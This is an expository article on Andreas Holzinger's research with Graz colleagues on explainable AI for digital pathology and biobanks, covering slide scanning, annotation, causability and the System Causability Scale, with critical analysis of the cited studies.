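# Andreas Holzinger's work on explainable AI in digital pathology and biobanking

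## Digital pathology, biobanks and the Graz collaboration

Andreas Holzinger is a computer scientist who works on explainable artificial intelligence (AI), methods that let a person see how a learning system reached its result. Much of his medical work concerns digital pathology, in which doctors diagnose disease from tissue scans on a screen and algorithms can analyse the same scans. He did this work at the Medical University of Graz in Austria, often with the pathologist Kurt Zatloukal and with Heimo Müller, who runs a machine learning group there. The central claim of their joint papers is that marking the pixels behind a result is not enough to explain it to a doctor, who needs to understand why those pixels are relevant to the disease. Holzinger and his collaborators therefore argue that researchers should measure how well an explanation conveys that understanding.

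Holzinger's profile at TU Graz, the city's technical university, lists a 1998 doctorate on a cognitive science topic and a 2003 habilitation (a qualification for professorships) in computer science. In *Interactive Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining in Biomedical Informatics*, Holzinger and Jurisica (2014) wrote that they aimed to support human intelligence with machine learning. Holzinger then headed the medical university's research unit for human–computer interaction. Zatloukal is a full professor of pathology. According to his speaker profile for Science Summit 2024, he coordinated the preparatory phase of BBMRI-ERIC, the European network of biobanks, and directed its Austrian branch until 2023. Müller connects the other two through his group, which works on explainability with Holzinger and on digitising archived samples with Zatloukal, according to the Medical University of Graz's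 *Diagnostik- und Forschungszentrum* page.

Since March 2022 Holzinger has been a professor at BOKU, the University of Natural Resources and Life Sciences in Vienna, where his post covers digital technology in farming and forestry. His ties to Graz continued after the move. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) granted 392,774 euros for his project on explainable AI in medicine, which ran from 2019 to 2025. The project's publication list includes a comparison of how pathologists and algorithms score a tumour marker, and papers on forestry machines.

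### From tissue to whole slide image

A diagnosis in pathology starts with tissue from an operation or a biopsy. The pathologist inspects it by eye and takes small pieces from it. The laboratory embeds these in paraffin wax or freezes them, cuts them into thin sections, places the sections on glass slides and stains them to make cells and their nuclei visible. Staff smear loose cells, such as those in a fluid sample, directly onto the glass. The pathologist then reads all the slides of a case together with the findings from the first inspection and any molecular tests.

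In digital pathology, a scanner produces a whole slide image, a high-resolution digital scan of an entire glass slide, which the pathologist can pan and zoom like a map. This scanning is extra work that radiologists mostly avoid because their machines capture images digitally. However, a laboratory can scan a slide years after the diagnosis, when it already knows what happened to the patient.

Digital pathology scans produce very large files. In *Towards the Augmented Pathologist* (2017), Holzinger, Malle and colleagues, including Müller and Zatloukal, took as their standard a 15 mm by 15 mm square scanned at 0.12 micrometres per pixel. Such a scan has 125,000 pixels along each side, or 15.6 billion in all. With one byte for each of three colour channels, it takes up 47 gigabytes before compression, which the paper rounds to 50. The paper puts typical radiology files at between half a megabyte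 and 50 megabytes.

Graz has the largest pathology institute in Austria, according to SPIDIA4P's *Medical University of Graz* page. In 2017 its staff made about 73,000 diagnoses a year from some 335,000 pathology slides, and the cytology laboratory produced another 25,000 slides. Stored uncompressed at full resolution, those 360,000 slides would fill about 17 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), but Holzinger and colleagues put the yearly need at almost one petabyte. They must therefore have assumed compression of roughly 17 to 1, or under 3 gigabytes a slide, unless they meant to scan many slides at a lower resolution. They also illustrate a setting of 0.24 micrometres per pixel, which produces a quarter as many pixels. They report that several studies found no effect of high-quality lossy compression on diagnosis, but add that some questions remain open.

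Their figure of about 20 trillion pixels for a colon cancer case looks far too high. It would equal some 1,280 full scans, while the Graz totals work out at about five slides per diagnosis. Cancer cases need more slides than most, and some scanners record several focal planes per slide, each as large as a full scan, but these factors don't seem enough to explain the difference.

### What a biobank adds

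A biobank is an organised collection of biological samples with linked data, kept for research. Huppertz and Holzinger (2014), in *Biobanks*, note that tissue without any information on its donor is of no use to a study, except perhaps for trying out a test kit. At Biobank Graz, the minimal record held the donor's age, gender and any date of death, along with the diagnosis, the type of sample and how staff had processed and stored it. Records for tumour samples also included stage, grade and whether the cancer had spread. These fields are valuable for machine learning because they can serve as the labels an algorithm trains on.

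Huppertz and Holzinger describe a study in which scientists collected samples from several biobanks and found what they took for differences between patients and healthy controls. On closer analysis, the measurements grouped by biobank. Their chapter is about laboratory markers, but an algorithm that reads slides could similarly mistake differences in laboratories' staining for signs of disease, and its accuracy figures might still look excellent.

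Müller, Zatloukal and Holzinger worked on the catalogues and records before they worked on explaining neural networks. Müller, Reihs and colleagues (2014) built a program for browsing about 1.4 million cancer records, described in *Analysis of biomedical data with multilevel glyphs*. It draws each case as a small block whose colour and shape represent attributes such as tumour size, and shows more attributes as the user zooms in. In *State-of-the-Art and Future Challenges in the Integration of Biobank Catalogues*, Müller, Reihs and colleagues (2015) used the technique to compare rectal and prostate cancer collections from Biobank Graz. Errors in the data were immediately visible, including patients aged zero and women with prostate cancer. The chapter's main proposal was to "close the research cycle" by adding whatever a study finds about a sample to that sample's record, so that the next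 study can use it.

Biobank Graz opened in 2007 as a publicly funded, non-profit facility. Huppertz and Holzinger put its holdings at nearly 6 million samples in 2014, and Huppertz, Bayer and colleagues put them at about 7.5 million in *Biobank Graz* (2016). Biobank Graz's *Key Performance Indicators 2025* (2026) list 7.4 million paraffin blocks, 14.7 million slides, 1.7 million liquid samples and 38,000 frozen ones, a total of close to 24 million items. Growth cannot account for the whole increase, because the biobank took in about 810,000 items in 2025, and a decade at that pace would add only 8 million. The older totals probably used a different way of counting.

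Most of this material has probably never been scanned. The 2017 paper gives a rate of about 1,000 slides a day in Graz, at which 14.7 million slides would take forty years, so only a selection can be scanned. Biobank Graz now offers three collections of scanned colorectal cancer slides under Zatloukal's lead, one each for clinical annotation, survival and vascular invasion. When Müller and Holzinger organised a symposium on AI in pathology in June 2019, the announcement on the BBMRI-ERIC website listed two obstacles, mass scanning and access to standardised annotations, the labels that experts add to slides.

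### Why a neural network is a black box

These algorithms are mostly convolutional neural networks, a form of deep learning. Such a network slides small filters over the image, and each filter responds where its pattern occurs. The network sets negative responses to zero, often keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, and sends the result to the next layer, whose filters detect patterns in those responses. After many layers, a last step turns the numbers into a probability for each class, such as tumour or healthy tissue. The filters are learned in training rather than written by hand. Training compares the network's probabilities with the correct labels and adjusts the filter values a little at a time to reduce the error.

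Researchers can inspect all of those values, but the values do not form a statement that a pathologist could agree or disagree with. The filters of the first layer can be displayed as small pictures, but the deeper layers respond to combinations that are much harder to show. Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019), in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, contrast this with MYCIN, an early program that recommended antibiotics by applying rules written in readable symbols. Although MYCIN could print the steps of its inference, it never entered routine clinical use, so a readable trace was evidently not enough to make a medical program succeed.

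The 2019 paper, which Zatloukal and Müller co-wrote, divides explanations into two kinds. A post hoc explanation is produced after the decision, for a model whose reasoning left no readable record. A common form is the saliency map, a heatmap over the image that shows each region's estimated relevance to the output. One way to compute it is layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues published in 2015. The method works backwards from the network's output score, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and got two thirds of its input from one neuron and one third from another, those two receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the whole score is eventually distributed over the pixels.

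An ante hoc explanation is built into the model, which people can read directly. A decision tree for cancer risk might split patients first by whether the tumour has reached the lymph nodes, then by whether it is larger than two centimetres, and finally assign each patient a risk class. Anyone can follow the splits that led to a patient's result.

According to Holzinger and colleagues, doctors do not simply insist on decision trees because the most accurate methods are often the least transparent. They also cite a counterexample, in which Caruana and colleagues built readable models from the records of hundreds of thousands of patients and matched the accuracy of the best opaque ones. But those models used attributes that already meant something to a doctor. A single pixel means nothing, so a tree based on pixel brightness would be readable only in the most formal sense. Post hoc methods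 are therefore the obvious option for whole slide images, but they have a serious limitation. A saliency map may show that a network relied on a group of cells at the edge of a tumour, but the viewer has to guess whether the size of their nuclei, their crowding or a staining flaw at the same spot mattered. This gap led the Graz group to propose causability, a measure of the causal understanding that an explanation gives an expert.

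### Machine aided pathology

*Towards the Augmented Pathologist* sets out a research programme, which its authors call incomplete, and contains no experiment. Its main contribution is an account of where in a pathologist's work an algorithm could help. They imagine a scale like the one for self-driving cars, from simple tools for sorting cells up to a fully autonomous pathologist. Their term "machine aided pathology" covers diagnosis in which machine intelligence contributes significantly to the decision, so merely replacing the microscope with a screen does not count.

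A pathologist gets a medical question along with the tissue, forms a first hypothesis, and zooms in on the areas that seem relevant, looking to confirm, extend or drop it. Much of this selection is unconscious, and according to the authors, novices and experts differ greatly in how long they take and how often they make mistakes. The authors see software as a way to reduce errors, make diagnoses more consistent and improve teaching. Their model is radiology, where reference works list the possible causes of a given pattern and sort them into common and uncommon ones.

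The next step is to detect and classify known features. The pathologist has settled on a central hypothesis and tests it by measuring features such as receptor status or growth rate in selected areas. If the measurements are inconclusive, the pathologist returns to an earlier hypothesis or asks a colleague. Standard algorithms for classifying and counting suit this step well. In 2017, Holzinger and colleagues did not know how to produce the annotated training slides without a great deal of expert labour, or whether an algorithm trained on one organ would work on another organ or with a different stain.

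In the last step the recognised features combine into a diagnosis and a prediction of survival, and the authors hope that machine learning will also find features nobody knew about. This is the boldest part of the paper, and they mark it as a hypothesis. Explanation matters most here, because a pathologist who doubts a count of dividing cells can count them again but has no such check for a feature that no textbook contains. If the software cannot show what the feature is and why it might matter, the pathologist can only take it on trust.

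Images alone would not be enough, and the authors see the "real added value" in joining the scans with patient records and molecular data from biobanks, such as gene sequences. One technique would convert a slide into a graph, a network in which each point represents a region of interest, such as a cell nucleus. These points could then connect to points from the written record and the molecular tests. Eventually a pathologist might select a region on the screen and receive the gene sequences that could explain its appearance. The authors acknowledge that linking one patient's data yields a graph with almost no information in its structure. The method therefore has to break every source down into small features that are comparable across sources, and they did not yet know how to do this for molecular data.

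The remaining element is the human-in-the-loop, an arrangement in which a person guides, corrects or approves what an algorithm does. People have always taken part in machine learning by labelling data beforehand, but Holzinger wants them involved during the learning itself. In the version for pathology, the algorithm recommends a diagnosis or related information, the pathologist accepts or rejects it, and the algorithm adjusts its internal parameters. It could also learn from the pathologist's eye movements at the microscope, without explicit feedback. Holzinger and his co-authors also propose a "super pathologist", a program that combines the best search strategies of many experts. They expect doctors and patients to dislike the idea, but recommend it for teaching.

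They claim that human experience in this loop narrows the search when there are too many possibilities to try, which is plausible, particularly for rare diseases with few examples. They also expect an algorithm that learns from experts to share their patterns of reasoning and so be easier to explain. That does not follow, because a network can reach every answer a pathologist approves of while relying on something the pathologist never looked at. Accepting or rejecting its recommendations would not reveal this, so experts would also need to give feedback on its reasons. The paper raises the related question of whether experts should judge only the final recommendation or help identify the relevant image regions, but leaves the choice to future studies.

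The loop also has drawbacks. Holzinger and colleagues concede that restricting an algorithm in this way may make it less general, and they say researchers should weigh this loss against any gain in explainability. They also worry that if a system gives a wrong result, its developers could try to blame the doctor whose advice went into it. They therefore want a tamper-proof log of what the doctor saw and answered, secure even against the system's own administrators. In their experience, experts are reluctant to share their knowledge without that protection.

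## Pathologists' explanations and annotated slides as ground truth

To check an algorithm's output for a tissue slide, researchers need a ground truth, a reference answer to compare it with. That answer may concern the diagnosis, the location of a feature such as a cluster of tumour cells, or the reason for the diagnosis. One of these can be well established while another is missing. For instance, if a tumour later spreads, that confirms it was malignant but doesn't show which cells on the slide were evidence of malignancy.

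In their 2019 paper, Holzinger and colleagues write that ground truth "cannot always be well defined", especially for a diagnosis. For the location of features, the main problem they see is that pathologists need a great deal of time to mark regions on such large images. They also reject the common assumption that people can always explain their decisions, and note that experts sometimes can't when a decision draws on many different kinds of information.

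They still want machine explanations to connect with the way experts explain. They argue that any explanation a person gives already refers to a human understanding of the disease, whereas most learning algorithms contain no causal model for an explanation to refer to. The claim covers only the explanations physicians give each other in medical reports, not those used in teaching or science. By this modest standard, a colleague has to be able to follow the explanation and check it on the slide, but the explanation doesn't have to prove what caused the disease.

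### One liver biopsy, explained twice

The paper's main example is an experienced pathologist's explanation of a liver biopsy. The diagnosis was steatohepatitis, an inflammation of a fatty liver, with mild scarring and an appearance that matched the alcoholic form. The diagnosis ended with the question "History of alcohol abuse?" The pathologist could not tell from the slide alone, because a liver can look much the same in someone who hardly drinks. Even the reference diagnosis therefore depended partly on information that a network trained only on slides would not have.

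The pathologist then gave a post hoc explanation consisting of twelve findings. Several were signs of the disease. Fat affected an estimated 30% of the liver tissue. Liver cells near the centres of the lobules, the small units that make up the organ, were swollen and contained clumps of protein called Mallory-Denk bodies, and white blood cells surrounded most of them. Other findings were normal. The lobules had kept their structure, and the liver cells lay in regular plates one cell thick. These findings matter because cirrhosis would have destroyed that structure. There is no obvious way to show them on a saliency map, since a preserved structure isn't located at any particular spot.

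The list would also be awkward to use as a training label. In one entry, the inflammation is confined to the portal fields, where blood vessels and bile ducts run between the lobules, but in another, white blood cells surround the swollen cells in the lobules' centres. A pathologist would probably take the first entry to mean that the inflammation in the portal fields had not crossed their borders, but a program that took both entries literally would find a contradiction.

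For the ante hoc explanation, the pathologist described how to examine any liver slide. The pathologist first checks the type, number and size of the specimens and the quality of the stain with the naked eye. The next step, at low magnification, is to check whether the lobules have kept their structure and count the portal fields, ideally 10 to 15 per slide (this biopsy had 10). At higher magnification, the pathologist chooses from set options to describe the portal fields, bile ducts, cell contents, nuclei, blood vessels and scarring. The layer of liver cells bordering a portal field, for example, may be preserved, partly destroyed, mostly destroyed or absent.

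This resembles a form more than a decision tree, because it only lists what to look at and in what order. Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the findings carry different weights and have causal relations, which an expert learns through training and experience. Neither explanation states these weights and relations, although they would matter most for teaching a machine to explain its decisions.

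The case is an illustration using one pathologist, not an experiment. The paper reports no second opinion on the same slide. It also doesn't test whether the twelve findings led to the diagnosis or whether some are just what a pathologist learns to put in a liver report.

### Cheaper labels and recordings of pathologists at work

In the 2023 review *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, Plass, Kargl and colleagues, including Holzinger and Müller, write that most classification algorithms in pathology train on labelled data. If the labels must show where a feature is, an expert has to annotate each relevant region. The difficulties include the size of the images, the different information visible at each magnification, and variation in colour between slides. In 2017, Holzinger and colleagues warned that even a large institute might not have enough cases of a given organ and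 disease stage, and called for common annotation formats so that institutes could pool their slides.

In their 2019 paper, Holzinger and colleagues recommend weakly supervised learning, which can use labels that are incomplete (only some slides have them), inaccurate (some are wrong) or inexact. An inexact label might indicate that a slide contains a tumour but not where, so the algorithm has to find regions that recur in tumour slides and are absent from healthy ones. They propose using the scores that pathologists already assign to whole slides as labels, and adding a relevance map made by observing the pathologist during diagnosis. The scores would require no extra work, and the map would give rough locations. They also want software to classify the arrangement of chromatin, the packaged DNA in each cell nucleus, and relate it to features that pathologists already know, so that a network's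 findings can be explained in familiar terms.

Weak supervision can also reveal features that no pathologist would have annotated. Plass and colleagues describe a weakly supervised algorithm that learned to predict survival in colorectal cancer. When experts examined the image clusters it associated with high risk, they found small groups of tumour cells close to fat cells, and called the feature tumour-associated fat. Researchers grading the algorithm by how well its reasons matched those of pathologists would have marked this feature as an error. Plass and colleagues add that independent studies would still have to confirm its link with survival.

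The relevance map rests on the idea that behaviour may reveal what experts can't put into words. This is plausible, since pathologists seem to have said little about how they work. *How does a pathologist make a diagnosis?* (2009) complains that people rarely discuss the activities behind a diagnosis in depth, and that training relies largely on apprenticeship. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of How a Pathologist Makes a Diagnosis* (2020), Pohn, Kargl and colleagues, among them Holzinger and Zatloukal, considered how to visualise the diagnostic process, including the path a pathologist takes and its phases. *Understanding and Explaining Diagnostic Paths* (2022) reports on observations that tracked the steps of a diagnosis to identify building blocks that could later be used to train algorithms.

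Researchers elsewhere have made similar recordings. Corvò (2018), in *Visual Analytics in Histopathology Diagnostics*, shows the traces of a pathologist who reviewed two breast cancer slides according to a professional protocol. Because the protocol prescribes what to assess, such as how far the tumour still forms glands, a researcher can tell which task the pathologist was doing at a given point, whereas a recording made without a protocol shows only where someone looked.

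A pathologist may look at a region for a long time without relying on it for the diagnosis. The region may have been confusing, or the pathologist may have been counting cells there, and may have recognised the decisive feature elsewhere at a glance. In *Predicting the attention trajectories of digital pathologists*, a summary of a funding proposal, Zelinsky, Samaras and colleagues (2018) described viewing behaviour as highly idiosyncratic and wrote that no one knew how, or even whether, it affected the diagnosis. A relevance map is therefore weak evidence of where the decisive feature is, and on its own it is hardly any evidence of the pathologist's reasons.

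To capture pathologists' reasons, Holzinger and colleagues propose writing down expert decision-making as a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations that state how each one depends on its causes. Researchers would then match the variables to features inside a neural network. But the causal structure of the disease differs from that of the pathologist's reasoning. Alcohol makes liver cells swell, whereas the pathologist sees swollen cells and then suspects alcohol. A perfect model of the reasoning would reproduce the pathologist's mistakes and explain the disease only as far as the pathologist understood it. Holzinger and colleagues ask for a model of human decision-making but also expect this research to give AI a model of reality, and they don't say how to get from one to the other.

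### Images whose explanation is known

Given these problems with real slides, it makes sense to test explanation methods on images for which the right answer is certain. Müller and Holzinger (2019) created such images in *Kandinsky Patterns* and named them after the painter Wassily Kandinsky. A Kandinsky Figure is a square picture containing geometric objects that differ in shape, colour, size and position. The objects don't overlap, and a person must be able to tell them apart easily. A Kandinsky Pattern is the set of all figures for which a given statement is true, and that statement is the pattern's ground truth.

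One of their statements requires two pairs of objects, each with a shared shape, where one pair also shares a colour and the other does not. Two yellow circles with a red and a blue triangle satisfy it. Someone who has seen a few examples might guess that the rule is "two pairs with the same shape". This is too broad, since two yellow circles with two red triangles fit the guess but break the real rule. The guess "two circles of the same colour and two triangles of different colours" is too narrow, since it excludes two blue squares with a red and a yellow circle, which obey the real rule.

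K_h is the set of figures that fit a hypothesis, and K_gt is the set of figures that fit the ground truth. The counterexamples are the figures that belong to one set but not the other, (K_h \ K_gt) ∪ (K_gt \ K_h). If there are none, the hypothesis is equivalent to the ground truth, even if the two are worded differently.

Müller and Holzinger invited other researchers to try three challenges. In one, they state the rule, which governs the shapes and colours of small objects arranged on big circles, squares and triangles. Of the other two, one uses nine circles in a grid and the other uses blue and yellow circles of equal size. In both, the task is to train a network that recognises the pattern and then to explain it in ordinary language. Each challenge includes figures that satisfy a rule close to the real one, so a program that has learned only a rough version of the rule should fail on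 them.

The limitation is that equivalence depends only on which figures a rule accepts, so a network could sort every figure correctly by a different method and still count as equivalent to the ground truth. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) uses a variant in which a model sees two images with a common pattern and has to choose a third that continues it. The paper reports that the task admits many reasoning shortcuts, which are ways of reaching right answers through wrong concepts. For example, a model might mix up two colours throughout and still choose the correct image.

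A Kandinsky Figure also has no underlying disease. It belongs to a pattern because it satisfies the statement that defines the pattern, whereas a liver's appearance results from what has happened to the liver. The figures are a useful first test because a method that fails on them is unlikely to do better on tissue, but success shows only that the method can recover a rule that somebody wrote down.

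### How far pathologists agree on reasons

Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, a group outside Graz, have since collected pathologists' explanations on a much larger scale. For *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (2024), they worked with 54 pathologists from ten countries, who had a median of 15 years' experience. Gleason grading rates how far a prostate tumour has lost the normal structure of glands, and the patterns in current use run from 3 to 5. The data were 1,015 images of tissue cores, which are small samples rather than whole slides.

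The researchers first obtained outlines of the Gleason patterns, in most cases from existing datasets. Three pathologists per image then marked areas within these outlines and chose an explanation for each, such as "poorly formed glands", from a prepared list of broad explanations and more detailed sub-explanations. The pathologists could disagree with the grade, but they knew it before they began, so they were often justifying someone else's decision after the fact.

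Agreement fell as the descriptions became more detailed. The table gives the share of tissue pixels on which the three pathologists agreed at each level.

| Level of detail | All three agreed | Two agreed | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleason pattern | 61.3% | 36.2% | 2.5% |
| Explanation | 45.4% | 41.1% | 13.6% |
| Sub-explanation | 30.0% | 37.8% | 32.2% |

The first row probably overstates the pathologists' agreement, because they had all received the same outlines and grades. Agreement also depended on the feature. The researchers used Fleiss' kappa to measure whether pathologists found the same features in an image, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 the agreement expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.61 for individual glands and 0.50 for poorly formed glands, but only 0.15 for single cells. For comedonecrosis, dead tissue inside tumour glands that matters for judging a patient's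 risk, it ranged from below zero in one group of annotators to 0.85 in another.

Mittmann and colleagues kept the pathologists' disagreement in the training data. If two pathologists labeled a pixel "poorly formed glands" and the third labeled it "individual glands", the network's target for that pixel was two thirds for the first label and one third for the second. The network predicts the probability of each explanation for every pixel, then adds up the probabilities of the explanations that belong to a Gleason pattern to get the probability of that pattern. On the test images, it reached a Dice score of 0.713 for Gleason patterns, against 0.691 for a network trained directly on the patterns. The Dice score is twice the overlap between the predicted and reference areas, divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match.

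The difference is small, but it counts against the view that an explainable model must be less accurate. Results for the explanations themselves were more mixed. Among the explanations the network predicted regularly, its accuracy ranged from 44% for poorly formed glands to 74% for individual glands. It hardly ever predicted the rarest ones, including comedonecrosis, as its most likely answer. The network also remains partly a black box. A pathologist can see that it assigned pattern 4 because it detected poorly formed glands, and can check whether they are there, but cannot see what made the network detect them.

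The study suggests that Holzinger's programme can use pathologists' explanations as a reference standard for broad features that most pathologists recognise. A single expert's list of fine details, like the one in the liver case, would be a poor standard because another expert might well write a different one. The annotators also knew the grade in advance, so even perfect agreement would have shown only that they justify a grade in the same way, which might not be how they reach one.

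### Tissue maps for slide archives

The Graz group's more recent work on annotation has a narrower aim. Fiala, Plass and colleagues (2025), in *From slides to AI-ready maps*, propose a standard description of what each whole slide image contains and where. Müller helped conceive and supervise the work, Holzinger is credited with reviewing and editing, and Zatloukal was not an author.

Biobanks often have a record of a patient's diagnosis but not of what each slide shows. Pathologists in Graz examined 7.4 million slides from about a million cases between 1984 and 2019. When a researcher requests scans, the biobank currently supplies the whole case, and pancreas cases in 2023 averaged nearly 18 slides each. Someone then has to look through them all to find the ones that show, say, both tumour and nerve tissue.

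A tissue map is a small image of the slide in three layers. The first gives the source of the material, usually the organ, the second gives the type of tissue, such as fat, muscle or nerve, and the third gives any pathological alteration, such as inflammation or a malignant tumour. Each value has a code from an international classification, so that different archives can use the same terms. Separate codes distinguish "unknown" from "not encoded". Software can calculate from the map what share of the tissue is fat or tumour, and an archive can then let users search by these shares. The main purpose is to help researchers assemble balanced sets of slides for training and testing algorithms.

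Fiala and colleagues ran a test on 99 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American collection. Annotators had marked only some areas of these slides. The team trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of five tissue types and one for all pathological alterations together, using 72 slides for training and 27 for testing. They took the organ from each slide's existing description. Average accuracy ranged from 90% for connective tissue to 95% for fat, and was 94% for alterations.

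These figures are less impressive than they look. They cover only the annotated areas and omit many of the unclear borders between tissues, where Fiala and colleagues observed that the classifiers performed poorly. Accuracy is also a misleading measure for rare tissue. Of the 38,998 test patches labelled with a tissue type, only 620 showed nerve, so a classifier that labelled no patches as nerve would have been right on more than 98% of them. The nerve classifier scored 94%. The comparison is rough because the published figure is an average over slides, but it gives no reason to think that a search for nerve tissue would work. An archive also could not use these test maps to tell a tumour from an inflammation, since the classifier put all alterations into one class. Fiala and colleagues present the results as preliminary and plan to train a single model for many tissue types on a larger and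 more balanced set of annotations, which pathologists will presumably have to supply.

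## Causability and the scale proposed to measure it

Causability is Holzinger's term, defined with colleagues in 2019, for how far an explanation brings a human expert to a set level of causal understanding effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily in a given context of use. A machine's explanation can be accurate and still have low causability if it doesn't help a doctor understand. They based the definition on usability, the quality of a product in use. An explanation is effective if it has enough detail, efficient if it takes little time and effort, and satisfactory if it serves the expert's decision. These criteria don't test whether the expert's resulting belief is true.

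Causality is a relation in the world, so alcohol damages liver cells whether or not anybody understands how. Explainability is technical, and a saliency map provides it by highlighting the cells that raised a network's score. Usability is about whether the doctor can open that map and find the right spot on it, and causability is about whether the doctor then understands why those cells point to the disease. *Human-centred artificial intelligence*, an article in the Austrian Science Fund's magazine scilog, uses the plainer phrase "identifiability of causes" for Holzinger's idea.

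The papers are inconsistent about what has causability. The 2019 abstract calls it a property of a person, but the definition treats it as a property of an explanation. Holzinger (2021), in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, calls it a property of human intelligence and also uses the word for the measurements themselves. Causability makes most sense as a relation between an explanation, its user and the situation. A heatmap that a liver specialist understands may mean nothing to a trainee, and Holzinger accepts that understanding depends on prior knowledge and expectations. A developer who quotes a causability score should therefore say who gave the ratings, because the score is not a fixed feature of the product.

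### What a machine's explanation has to refer to

The formal account comes from Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*. They write any statement s, by a person or a machine, as

s = f(r, k, c)

Here r stands for representations of a fact that nobody has observed directly, k for existing knowledge and c for context. In the liver case, the fact might be that alcohol had inflamed the liver, and r would include the stained slide. The pathologist's k includes tacit knowledge from experience, while a network's k is whatever its algorithm contains. The context is the physical surroundings for the pathologist and the runtime environment for the network.

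Holzinger and his co-authors don't specify f, so nobody can calculate a diagnosis from the formula. It is more useful for finding out why two diagnoses differ. If a pathologist and a network disagree, the pathologist may have read the patient's history (a different r), may know of a rare disease missing from the training data (a different k), or may have been working in a hurry (a different c). A saliency map would show only which parts of its own r the network used.

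Each statement is based on a model of the unobserved fact, m_h for the human and m_m for the machine. Ideally the two models would be the same, and both statements would agree with the ground truth. In practice the ground truth of a diagnosis may be uncertain, and most machine models rely on correlations. Explainability highlights the relevant parts of the machine's representations and of m_m, without reference to m_h. Causability requires m_h because the user has to understand the explanation in human terms.

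According to Holzinger and colleagues, researchers can measure the causability of a machine's explanation only if the underlying model, m_m, is causal or somebody has defined a mapping between m_m and m_h. (The 2020 paper applies the first condition to m_h, apparently by mistake, since it adds that most machine learning algorithms don't meet it.) Most networks that analyze slides would therefore need the mapping.

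Holzinger compares this task to identifying similar areas on two different maps. He cites a Toronto project in which a network processed 840,000 image tiles of tissue and described each one with 512 numbers. Some of the features it had learned correlated with tissue structures that already had names. This gives a pathologist familiar words for part of what the network detects, but a correlation doesn't establish that the structure produced the network's output, let alone that it plays a part in the disease. Holzinger calls the mapping necessary but not sufficient for understanding.

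Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that explanations do have a ground truth, which is the causal model that governs the relevant system, and that researchers keep disagreeing because this model is so hard to obtain. If he is right, an explanation could satisfy every pathologist who reads it and still be wrong. Holzinger's definition doesn't rule that out, since it requires causal understanding without specifying who checks it.

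### Three levels of causal question

The 2019 paper uses a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to specify what an expert should understand. The lowest level is association, written P(y | x), the probability of y given that one has seen x. For a slide, this level concerns what a pathologist can infer about a disease from a visible feature.

The next level is intervention, written P(y | do(x), z), the probability of y if somebody makes x happen in a patient with known characteristics z. The paper's example is whether a treatment would cure the patient. The "do" matters because observing x and making x happen can lead to different probabilities of y. Pearl's illustration is a medicine whose takers recover faster, perhaps only because they are wealthy enough to afford it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of takers and 50% of non-takers recover, and that wealth accounts for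 the whole gap. P(recovery | medicine) is then 0.8 and P(recovery | no medicine) is 0.5, but giving the medicine to a patient would not change that patient's chances.

Counterfactuals form the highest level. P(y_x | x′, y′) is the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened. If a patient recovered after treatment, a doctor may ask whether the treatment was responsible, that is, whether the patient would have recovered without it.

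A slide on its own supports only association, because it records the tissue at one moment. The paper's example questions for the two higher levels are about treatment, and answering them takes other evidence. Holzinger later related these levels more closely to the image by proposing an interface in which experts ask "what if the cells are slightly bigger". If enlarging the cells in the image raised the network's tumour probability, the pathologist would know that cell size, or something that changed along with it, affects the output. That would be a causal finding about the network, but it would not establish that large cells matter in the disease.

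Changing the distribution of the inputs also poses a technical problem because it may break the assumptions behind a model and make its results unreliable, as *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* points out. Artificially enlarged cells may not resemble anything in the training data. The same survey describes Holzinger's scale and objects that measuring how causal an explanation is may not make medical decisions easier.

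### Ten statements and one score

The 2019 paper called for methods to measure effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction at each of Pearl's three levels, nine measurements in all. The System Causability Scale, published the following year, is much simpler. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. Holzinger and colleagues adapted it from the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke created in 1986 at the Digital Equipment Corporation. They wanted a quick way to tell whether an explanation, or the interface that presents it, suits its purpose.

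Their only worked example is from cardiology, not pathology. A doctor from the Ottawa Hospital rated the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from sex, age, smoking, total and HDL cholesterol, blood pressure and treatment for high blood pressure.

| Item | Statement, shortened | Doctor's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The data included all relevant known causal factors in enough detail | 3 |
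| 2 | I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 |
| 3 | I could change the level of detail | 5 |
| 4 | I needed no support to understand the explanations | 5 |
| 5 | The explanations helped me to understand causality | 5 |
| 6 | I could use the explanations with what I already know | 3 |
| 7 | I found no inconsistencies between explanations | 5 |
| 8 | Most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly | 3 |
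| 9 | I needed no further references, such as guidelines | 4 |
| 10 | I received the explanations promptly and efficiently | 5 |

The ratings add up to 43, so the score is 43/50 = 0.86. This is not a percentage, because the lowest possible score is 0.20, from a user who strongly disagrees with every statement and so gives 10 points. A user who is neutral throughout gives 30 points, or 0.60. If the scale started at zero, the Framingham score would be (0.86 − 0.20)/0.80, or about 0.83.

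The usability scale, by contrast, converts each answer to a number from 0 to 4 and multiplies the sum by 2.5, so scores run from 0 to 100 and neutral answers give 50. Its average of 68 comes from extensive usability research. A score of 0.68 on the causability scale is therefore not an established average. The point equally far along the causability range would be 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.68, or about 0.74, but that would not be an average either, because the questions are different and Holzinger and his co-authors report no norms for their scale.

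### What the score can hide

Adding up the ratings treats the step from "disagree" to "neutral" as equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Holzinger and colleagues themselves write that such ratings are ordinal, meaning that the answers have an order but not necessarily equal distances between them. They add that researchers who apply the wrong statistics to these ratings are more likely to draw wrong conclusions.

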